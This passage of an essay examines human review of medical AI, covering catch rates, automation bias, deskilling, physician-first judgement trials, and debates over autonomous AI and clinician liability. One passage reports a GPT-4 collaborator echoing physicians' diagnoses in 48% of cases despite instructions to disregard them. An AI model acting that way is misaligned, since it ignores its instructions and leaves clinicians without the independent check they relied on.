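In the first example, review removes about two-fifths of the errors. In the second, the AI is better, and the clinician rarely sees it fail and catches fewer of its mistakes. The error rate after review is slightly higher than the AI's 2% alone. Patients are still better off than in the first example, but the improvement comes entirely from the AI.

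The share of the AI's errors that a clinician must catch for review to improve the overall result rises steeply as the AI gets more accurate. A clinician who spoils 1% of the AI's correct outputs must catch more than 19% of its errors when it is wrong in 5% of cases, 49% when it is wrong in 2%, and 99% when it is wrong in 1%. If the AI is wrong in fewer than about 1% of cases, that clinician would make the overall result worse even by catching every error. This is part of the case for letting AI decide alone.

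Dratsch's experiment gives rough real values. The AI's error rate was 30%. The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of the errors and gave a wrong score in 17.7% of the cases where the suggestion was right. Their remaining error rate works out to 28.7%, barely better than the 30% from accepting every suggestion. For the inexperienced radiologists it is 38.3%, clearly worse. BI-RADS scoring involves a lot of judgement, so the false-correction rate was probably much higher than it would be for a drug dose or an allergy. In the g-AMIE trial, the overseers' edits made diagnoses worse more often than they improved them.

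Checking appears to work far better when the drafts are poor and the clinician knows what they should contain. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI documentation tools, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The checkers must therefore have corrected at least 88% of the errors. The review also warns that omissions are harder to catch.

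The formula's main weakness is that it counts every error equally. In the second example, the clinician removes 80 errors and adds 98. Review would still reduce the total harm if the average error it removed was more than about 1.2 times as harmful as the average error it added. That is plausible if clinicians concentrate on allergies and doses and the errors they add are mostly in wording, but less so if the worst errors are omissions.

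Hospitals would also have to measure the rates. A software company can estimate *e* before it sells a product, although *e* may change with the hospital's patients. Only the hospital can measure *d* and *f*, because they depend on its staff, how much time the staff have and how the screen presents the output.

### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on AI for years may also become worse at the task, and so less able to notice when the AI has done it badly. In the formula, this deskilling is a gradual fall in *d*. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues expected pilots to lose skill in the same way by relying on the autopilot.

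The most widely discussed medical evidence concerns colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after.

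The drop is large, but it may not be a loss of skill. The study was not randomised, and the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

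Detection was also puzzlingly low with the AI switched on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the software helps and the doctors had lost only some unaided skill, one might have expected the assisted rate to exceed the old one. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of the loss, or something else was lowering detection whether or not the AI was on. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating.

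A longer study found no such decline in detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one Japanese centre for three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while the performance of those with low detection rates did not change. None of the doctors was a beginner, and the study team included developers of the AI.

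However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that in the Japanese data doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the procedures without AI. It attributes this to AI drawing doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. If so, the doctors kept their skill but used it less well when the software was on, much like the breast-screening readers who overlooked unmarked cancers.

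van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, prefer to speak of *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a reasonable view of polyp detection, but a doctor who has to approve AI output needs those abilities every day.

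Even a moderate decline in the catch rate would matter. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the catch rate in the first worked example fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, the remaining error would rise from 2.95% to 3.6%. This only illustrates the scale, because finding polyps and catching software errors are different tasks.

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) calls this *never-skilling* and argues that junior doctors who don't put cases together themselves may not form sound mental models of disease. A junior doctor who condenses a long record into one page has to decide which facts matter, and can learn from a senior colleague that, for example, an old stomach bleed should have come first. If AI does the organising, the junior doctor may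 later have to check summaries without having learned to write one.

People also remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ warns that clinicians who use ambient scribes may therefore recall less about their patients. Weaker recall would undermine the main safeguard against errors in a scribe's note, which is the doctor's own memory of the visit.

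Direct evidence about medical trainees is scarce, so the nearest experiment comes from software. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The trial used a single short task and did not test whether the gap would persist over a career.

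### Judging the case before seeing the AI's view

An obvious way to keep clinicians from anchoring on an AI's answer is to make them commit to their own before they see it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers, then read the AI's and could revise theirs. In both groups, the AI could also set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

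Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who judged first scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then 82% after seeing the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better than those who judged first.

Judging first did not make physicians more accurate in Everett and colleagues' trial. But the AI was usually right, and physicians who defer more to an AI that is usually right will tend to score higher. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show whether judging first helps physicians reject bad advice, which is the main reason for recommending it. In the group that judged first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's view and fell in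 12.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them, and only 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of little use as a check on them, so a hospital that wants a second opinion should run the AI without showing it the physician's answers and compare the two afterwards.

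Judging first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital can use that record to work out how often the advice improved or worsened the answer. In the trial, judging first added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

The remedy works better for decision support than for organising. A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, but a doctor who relies on an AI summary to learn a patient's history can't judge that history beforehand. The closest a doctor can come is to write down a few questions before reading the summary, such as whether the patient has ever had a serious bleed, and then check whether the summary answers them.

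### Warnings, planted errors and time

Software can also show clinicians when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, generated by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

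This is one of the more promising results, but other AI systems now do much of the checking. They may be better at noticing errors that a researcher has planted than errors that language models commonly make, since they might make those too. Showing clinicians the AI's reasons is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which doing so did not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increased clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations.

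Hospitals could also use planted errors, like those in these experiments, as a routine safeguard. They would insert known mistakes into a small share of AI outputs, check whether clinicians caught them, and remove any that were missed before they could affect a patient. This would measure the catch rate and keep errors frequent enough that clinicians continue to look for them. In Dratsch's experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row had built up the readers' trust, and an occasional planted error might have limited it.

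Such a programme would need a fair number of planted errors. If clinicians caught 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could easily lie between 46% and 74%. The errors would also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or clinicians would learn to spot only the planted kind. Copies of old cases would be safer to use than live records, where a planted error that someone forgot to remove could injure a patient.

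Protected review time, which is reserved for checking and cannot be filled with appointments, addresses the pressure that AHRQ describes. However, it uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, editing notes for 20 patients a day would take an hour and a half. More time should make a careful check possible, but it does not restore attention that has faded because errors are rare.

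Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly practise with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, to preserve the underlying skill. They also recommend separate audits of how clinicians perform with and without it. The European transplant society's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), also recommends practice without AI. If the AI improves care, patients treated while it is off lose that benefit, which is a reason to prefer simulation. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

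Hospitals could instead ask clinicians to read only the cases the AI is unsure about, as Rajpurkar proposes, and the formula strengthens the case for doing so. In the second worked example, the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If it can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 150 of those errors, a clinician who reviews only those cases, with the same 40% catch rate, corrects 60 errors and spoils about 9 correct outputs. That leaves 149 errors, compared with 218 if the clinician reviews everything and 200 with no review. With a tenth of the cases to read, the clinician could also spend longer on each and would find an error in about one case in seven, often enough to stay alert.

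The gain disappears if the AI is confident when it is wrong, like the scribe that recorded an aspirin allergy from an inaudible answer. Selective review also lets 9,000 outputs take effect without a clinician looking at them.

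## Whether the clinician should keep the decision

Under selective review, a clinician still decides the doubtful cases. Some critics would let AI decide alone, because they think the usual division gives the decision to the weaker party. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel made this case in *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* compares AI alone with physicians alone and with *hybrid care*, in which a clinician and an AI system contribute to the decision. The physician Robert Wachter argues that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and AI alone the "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors expect the reverse for medicine's cognitive work.

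### The argument for AI alone

The argument has four steps.

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: drawing relevant information out of the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
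3. Once AI alone consistently beats humans alone at a task, it also beats humans and AI together.
4. A clinician who stays in the loop to correct the AI will therefore probably make care worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports a forecast that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, though not necessarily in use in hospitals by then. Emanuel says nobody has yet settled how to regulate such systems, who is liable for their mistakes or how to pay for them.

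The third step matters most, and it does not follow from the first two, because a doctor might still improve on a superior AI by catching its occasional blunder. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports Emanuel's answer that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. This is the review formula with a very low AI error rate. The article also cites *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

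The authors also point to chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But an AI system that reads a medical record may lack the decisive fact, whereas a chess program has the complete position. A chess game also ends in a result that shows who played better, while in medicine often nobody finds out whether the diagnosis was right.

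Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. According to Southwick, Neal Khosla wrote that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. In another essay, Vinod Khosla discloses that he has invested in a primary care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong.

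### AI alone against physicians alone

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from written or acted cases. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Medical Economics report the first two results below, which Emanuel and his co-authors cite. The third comes from a *Nature* study reported by Hindustan Times.

| System | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
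| AMIE (Google) | Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| MIRA (built on OpenAI's GPT-4o) | Correct diagnosis in 311 cases in a simulated record system | 87.8% | 78.1% |

Such tests can put physicians at a disadvantage. Another test the article cites compared a Microsoft system with physicians on 56 difficult cases. The system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

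AMIE's lead may shrink in a real clinic. In the Boston study, evaluators did not rate AMIE's treatment plans above those of the clinicians, who had the physical examination and full record that clinicians lack in a text simulation.

The test of MIRA was closer to ordinary hospital work than a single written question is. Jakob Kather's team in Dresden used more than 500 real emergency department cases, according to Nature Asia. MIRA could look up a patient's history and examination results, order blood tests and scans, then decide on a diagnosis and treatment. *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports more than 85,000 available actions and describes the main comparison group as four board-certified physicians. MIRA's 9.7-point lead amounts to about 30 more correct diagnoses in 311 cases.

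MIRA, though, looked up findings that a clinician had already recorded rather than examining patients itself. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* also notes that MIRA matched or exceeded physicians on many conditions but not all, and that no real hospital was using it. MIRA's developers are more cautious than Emanuel. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents it as a co-pilot.

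The 2026 study of OpenAI's o1 model also used real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission to hospital. At each point, the model had only the electronic record and the limited information physicians had at the time. Overall it outperformed two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Two physicians are a very small sample, and another pair might have done better or worse, but the comparison is still valuable because it used messy hospital records rather than cases written for a test.

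Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the word "superhuman" for this line of work in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The title limits the claim to reasoning, and within that limit the evidence for the first step is strong. o1 and GPT-4o are now old models, so current ones would probably do even better.

### Whether hybrid care beats AI alone

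For the third step, Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where humans outperformed the AI, combining the two improved the result. Where the AI outperformed humans, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Combinations lost accuracy in decision-making tasks and gained significantly more in content-creation tasks. These findings give some support for having clinicians and AI write notes together, but not for having them make diagnoses together.

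A more directly relevant 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Medical Economics quotes the review's conclusion that the teams did not outperform medical AI alone. This is weaker than the *JAMA* claim because it suggests that the clinician adds no accuracy on average, not that the clinician makes the result worse.

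A doctor working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, even if she is sometimes right when it is wrong. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, the AI diagnoses 900 correctly and the doctor 750, and their errors are unrelated. Only the AI is right in 225 cases, only the doctor in 75, and neither in 25. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 975 right, but if the doctor always sticks to her own answer, the team gets 750. For the team to beat the AI, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where overruling it changes whether the diagnosis is correct, even though the AI is right in three-quarters of the cases where only one of them is right.

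The 75 cases are valuable if someone can find them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out. The best results came from combining the answers of several people and several AI systems, whereas the medical bodies propose that a single clinician accept or reject what the AI produces.

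Better design can also help a single clinician. epocrates reports one of the starkest comparisons in the *JAMA* article. GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians who used it had 76%. Everett and colleagues later tested their collaborative version of GPT-4 on the same cases with the same scoring, and found no significant difference between physicians who used it and the AI alone. Much of the earlier gap therefore probably came from the way physicians used the chatbot. Even with the better design, the physicians did not measurably improve on the AI.

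Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials of clinicians working with language models and similarly found that the teams did not always outperform the model alone, though the evidence was highly uncertain. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The chest X-ray study that Rajpurkar described is a counterexample.

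The authors also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates points out that the models behind the authors' own evidence are also outdated. But if an old model beat physicians, newer ones probably would too, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about them.

### A trial that followed patients

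A diagnosis is useful only if it leads to better care, so the most important evidence comes from trials that follow patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial of this kind at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Much of Kenya's primary care is provided by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The trial randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to read what the officer typed into the record and offer advice on diagnosis and treatment. Officers were free to ignore the advice.

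Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range amounts to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. On this evidence, a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

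The news reports that AI improved diagnosis in the trial refer to a different measure. Experts read the notes of 2,000 consultations and judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the officer had AI. Some of that improvement may be in how officers wrote up the case. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses the trial to warn against the *JAMA* argument. Decades of work on healthcare quality have found that better scores on process measures do not necessarily mean better care, and most studies favouring AI measure processes.

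But some of the trial's results support Emanuel's view. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 71.6%. If the AI had acted alone, many more patients would have received the care it advised.

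The trial cannot show whether patients would have recovered more often with AI alone, because none received such care. There was also little room for improvement, since 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

### Replies to the case for AI alone

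In reply to the *JAMA* article, Eric Topol wrote that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not test real-world medicine. Emanuel largely accepts this. He told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blamed on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Hospitals can't let AI act alone until someone tests it, and they can't easily test it until the rules allow it to act alone. A good trial would break this circle in a way that a better model would not.

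A second reply is that clinicians can notice things the record leaves out. A clinician writing for Advisory Board (2026) recalls moments in intensive care when the data looked stable and the patient did not. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that double-checks her work, with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool could not have examined the child itself, so in this case the finding depended on both Njeri and the tool.

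These examples are good evidence that patients need someone to examine them, but weaker evidence that the same person must decide. If clinicians are better at noticing things at the bedside and AI is better at working out what those things mean, the efficient arrangement is for the clinician to gather the information and the AI to decide, which is close to the reverse of what the medical bodies propose. The reply will also weaken as sensors and cameras record more of the examination, although surgery, childbirth and other physical care will need people for longer.

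### Choices that depend on the patient

Better technology is less likely to weaken the reply based on patients' values. In NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, gives the example of two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 such men, fewer than three in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years whichever option they chose, but it spread about twice as often in those who chose monitoring.

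Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is likely to kill him before the cancer does, and he has seen a friend left diminished by radiation. His doctor recommends monitoring. On a test of diagnostic accuracy, the right answer would be the same for both men, but there is no single correct treatment against which to grade an AI.

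Greater diagnostic accuracy doesn't answer this point, but the point mainly supports giving the decision to the patient and doesn't establish that a clinician must make it. An AI system could ask Marcus how he feels about waiting, and might have more time to listen than a busy doctor. Parsons's examples also depend on a doctor who has known Tomás for years, and many patients have no such doctor. A clinician can offer a relationship in which the patient may say things that no questionnaire would bring out. Whether patients would confide as much in an AI is an empirical question.

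Many patients may want a person to be involved. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in healthcare if a human made the final review. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Emanuel concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine.

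A patient can reasonably prefer that a person decide even if AI is more accurate, so better models won't make that preference unreasonable, though familiarity with AI may change it. But offering human review as a safeguard is misleading if the review rarely catches errors. Hospitals could tell patients how AI alone and hybrid care compare for the specific task and let them choose. In the earlier example, AI alone would have correctly diagnosed 150 more patients in 1,000 than the doctor alone, and some patients would give up that advantage to have a person decide.

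The choice is different for people who have no doctor. Agweyu and colleagues report about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. For a patient who would otherwise see nobody, AI alone may be a large improvement even if it is worse than a good physician. The Indian physician Rajiva Gupta nevertheless warns in Hindustan Times against AI-only care for Indians who can't afford a doctor. He wants the systems tested on Indian patients first, because those that worked elsewhere may not work as well in India.

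Emanuel himself points out that hospitals lose power and suffer cyberattacks, and then need doctors who can work without AI. This need does not depend on whether clinicians or AI are more accurate. It is a reason to keep enough skilled clinicians, but not to have them approve every decision when the systems are working.

### Authority that AI has to earn

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 falls between giving clinicians a permanent veto and letting AI decide alone. It covers *agentic* AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when it performs clinical functions. Kallur explains that authority depends on evidence and can change with performance, risk or the technology itself. A clinic that wants to use such a system has four questions to answer.

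1. *Function.* What does the AI do, for which patients and in what setting?
2. *Evidence and risk.* What shows that it can perform this function, and what happens if it fails? The worse the possible failure, the stricter the review should be.
3. *Authority and oversight.* What may it do without asking, and what supervision does it need from people or the institution?
4. *Accountability.* Who answers for the risks and results, given each party's authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm?

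The clinic should return to the second and third questions as it monitors the system. KFF notes that the framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers, though the AMA says it will use the questions to guide its work on liability, licensing and regulation.

This framework is closer to Emanuel's position than the AMA's June policy is, which called for an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. If evidence can justify giving AI authority, strong enough evidence could in principle justify letting it do a particular task without a clinician's approval. The framework differs from the *JAMA* argument mainly in granting authority separately for each task and patient group. Success at diagnosing written cases would not justify letting a system prescribe, and success with adults would not justify letting it treat children.

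Kallur's summary leaves clinics to decide the hardest part, how much evidence is enough. Their choice of comparison also matters, because an AI system might beat the average clinician but lose to a well-designed team, or beat both in a city hospital but neither in a rural clinic. A trial comparing all three would be the fairest basis for granting authority, but judging by the Kenyan numbers, few clinics could run one for general primary care.

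### Insulin doses within set limits

Such evidence is easier to collect for insulin. Many people with type 2 diabetes start on a low dose and raise it in small steps until their blood sugar reaches a target. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin dose. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

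Suppose a doctor sets a target for morning blood sugar and allows a daily dose between 10 and 40 units. If the patient's readings stay high, the software might raise the dose from 14 units to 16, but it could not go above 40. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' stages, the software selects each dose within a range the doctor has selected. This goes beyond organising, because no clinician authorises the particular change, but the doctor has still made a decision about this particular patient. The doctor therefore has closer control than one who chooses which kinds of scan an AI may clear for thousands of people.

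A randomised trial from 2023, cited in the *JAMA* paper, tested a similar idea. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it in the standard way. This was probably because the AI could respond to new readings between appointments, while patients in standard care had to wait for a clinician. The AI probably did not reason about insulin better than the physicians did.

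The trial's result is closer to a benefit for patients than a high score on a written case is, because patients usually have high blood sugar while they are on the wrong dose. But it is still an intermediate measure. Showing that such software prevents complications would take much longer, and a safety study would have to count episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

Insulin dosing suits limited autonomy because blood sugar readings show within days whether a dose change has worked, and a maximum dose limits the harm from a mistake. A wrong diagnosis of dizziness, by contrast, may go unnoticed for months, and no simple limit separates the safe answers from the dangerous ones. Under the AMA's principle, AI could therefore earn authority over insulin doses long before it earned authority over diagnosis, even if it were equally good at both.

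Utah has a pilot with the company Doctronic in which AI renews prescriptions, according to a resolution that went before the AMA in 2026. Even a routine-looking renewal means deciding that the patient should stay on the drug, which may be wrong if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated or another doctor has added a medicine that interacts with it. Nobody appears to have published results from the pilot, so it is not yet evidence that AI should have this authority.

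## Whether the clinician can fairly be held responsible

If software renews a prescription by itself and the drug harms the patient, no clinician made that decision. The medical bodies favour an arrangement in which a clinician always makes the decision, and some supporters care more about this than about accuracy. They conclude that clinicians who make the decision can also answer for it.

### The case for one answerable person

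After a serious mistake, patients usually want to know what happened and who will put it right. A doctor can explain the decision, apologise and change how she works, and a licensing board can discipline her if she fell short. Software can't do this, and a complaint to the company that made it may never reach anyone who knows the case. The doctor also has a stake in getting the decision right, because she may lose the patient's trust, her reputation or her licence if she gets it wrong. Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors and dentists in legal disputes, calls the logic of human sign-off straightforward because people bring professional judgement.

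This argument holds whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate, but only if the doctor had a real chance to get the decision right.

### Knowledge and control

A doctor deserves blame for a bad decision only under certain conditions. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) cite control over the decision and awareness of its consequences as two conditions that are hard to meet when the AI is opaque. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say a person might legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Duke Health's *Comment* lists similar conditions for effective oversight and adds knowledge of the AI system. Knowledge has to include what a person could reasonably have found out, because otherwise ignorance would always be an excuse.

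Suppose the man whose old stomach bleed was missing from the AI summary bleeds again on his new blood thinner. At least three parties could have prevented it:

| | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | That he had once bled badly, by asking him or searching the old notes | The questions she asked, the prescription |
| Hospital | How far back the tool reads, and how much time doctors have to check it | The tool's settings, the training, the length of appointments |
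| Developer | The limit on how much text the tool reads, and what it tends to omit | The limit, and whether the screen states it |

The doctor had full control over the prescription but lacked the decisive fact. That is partly her own doing, because she asked only about recent bleeding, and asking whether he had *ever* had a serious bleed would have taken a few more seconds. How much blame she deserves beyond that depends on what the screen showed. If the summary was labelled as covering only the past three years, she ignored a warning. If it was headed "Medical history", with no dates, most careful doctors might have made the same mistake.

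The hospital's share of the responsibility depends on what it expected of the clinician. A hospital that buys the tool to save reading time, and then shortens appointments, can't fairly blame her for not reading eight years of notes. The developer knows the tool's limits best and is the only party that can redesign it. It deserves less blame if it stated the relevant limit clearly and the hospital chose to hide the notice.

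AI scribes raise a similar problem, because clinicians may have to answer for notes they did not fully write. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns against confusing this formal responsibility with effective oversight.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The researcher M.C. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

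Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this switched off several safeguards. Two helmsmen then failed to notice which station was steering, partly because the screen showed it in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

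*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to medicine. A *liability sink* is a clinician who absorbs the legal consequences of an AI recommendation without much say in how the AI reached it, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself as a potential liability sink in the paper's conflict-of-interest statement.

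The criticism concerns the common design in which AI recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts it or substitutes her own decision. Suppose the software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for people of the patient's ethnicity, and its advice may also make her doubt her own assessment. If she decides first and then compares her decision with the recommendation, she avoids the problem only when the two agree.

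Lawton and colleagues also worry about the clinician's health. Clinicians involved in an error often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault. Some become "second victims", with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many cope by working out what went wrong and changing how they practise, but that is hard if nobody can explain the AI's mistake, and they may conclude that they should stop using the tool.

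The paper shows how clinicians could become liability sinks, but not how often they do. Its main example of a person taking the blame is a driver whose Tesla hands back control less than a second before a crash. A family doctor usually has more time and can order a test or phone a colleague. The comparison fits better when a doctor has 20 AI drafts to sign at the end of a shift.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that AI should often stop short of recommending a treatment. In the diabetes case, it could predict the patient's blood results and heart-attack risk under each treatment, for the doctor and patient to discuss. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understood and controlled. That is probably true, but it doesn't solve the problems that can arise when AI only organises information. The doctor who prescribed the blood thinner received no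 recommendation and had good reason to feel that the decision was hers, but she still lacked the knowledge she needed to make it.

### What the person in the loop is for

Hospitals and regulators often require human review without saying what the reviewer should achieve. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a human in the loop may play. Most of the medical examples here are invented.

| Role | Purpose | Medical example |
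|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit the result to the patient, counter bias | Rejecting a risk estimate that assumes transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | Working from paper during a cyberattack |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explaining why surgery is unwise |
| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person | Hearing objections before treatment stops |
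| Accountability | Bear the liability or censure | Signing the treatment order |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has acted on a concern | Ticking a review box that nobody audits |
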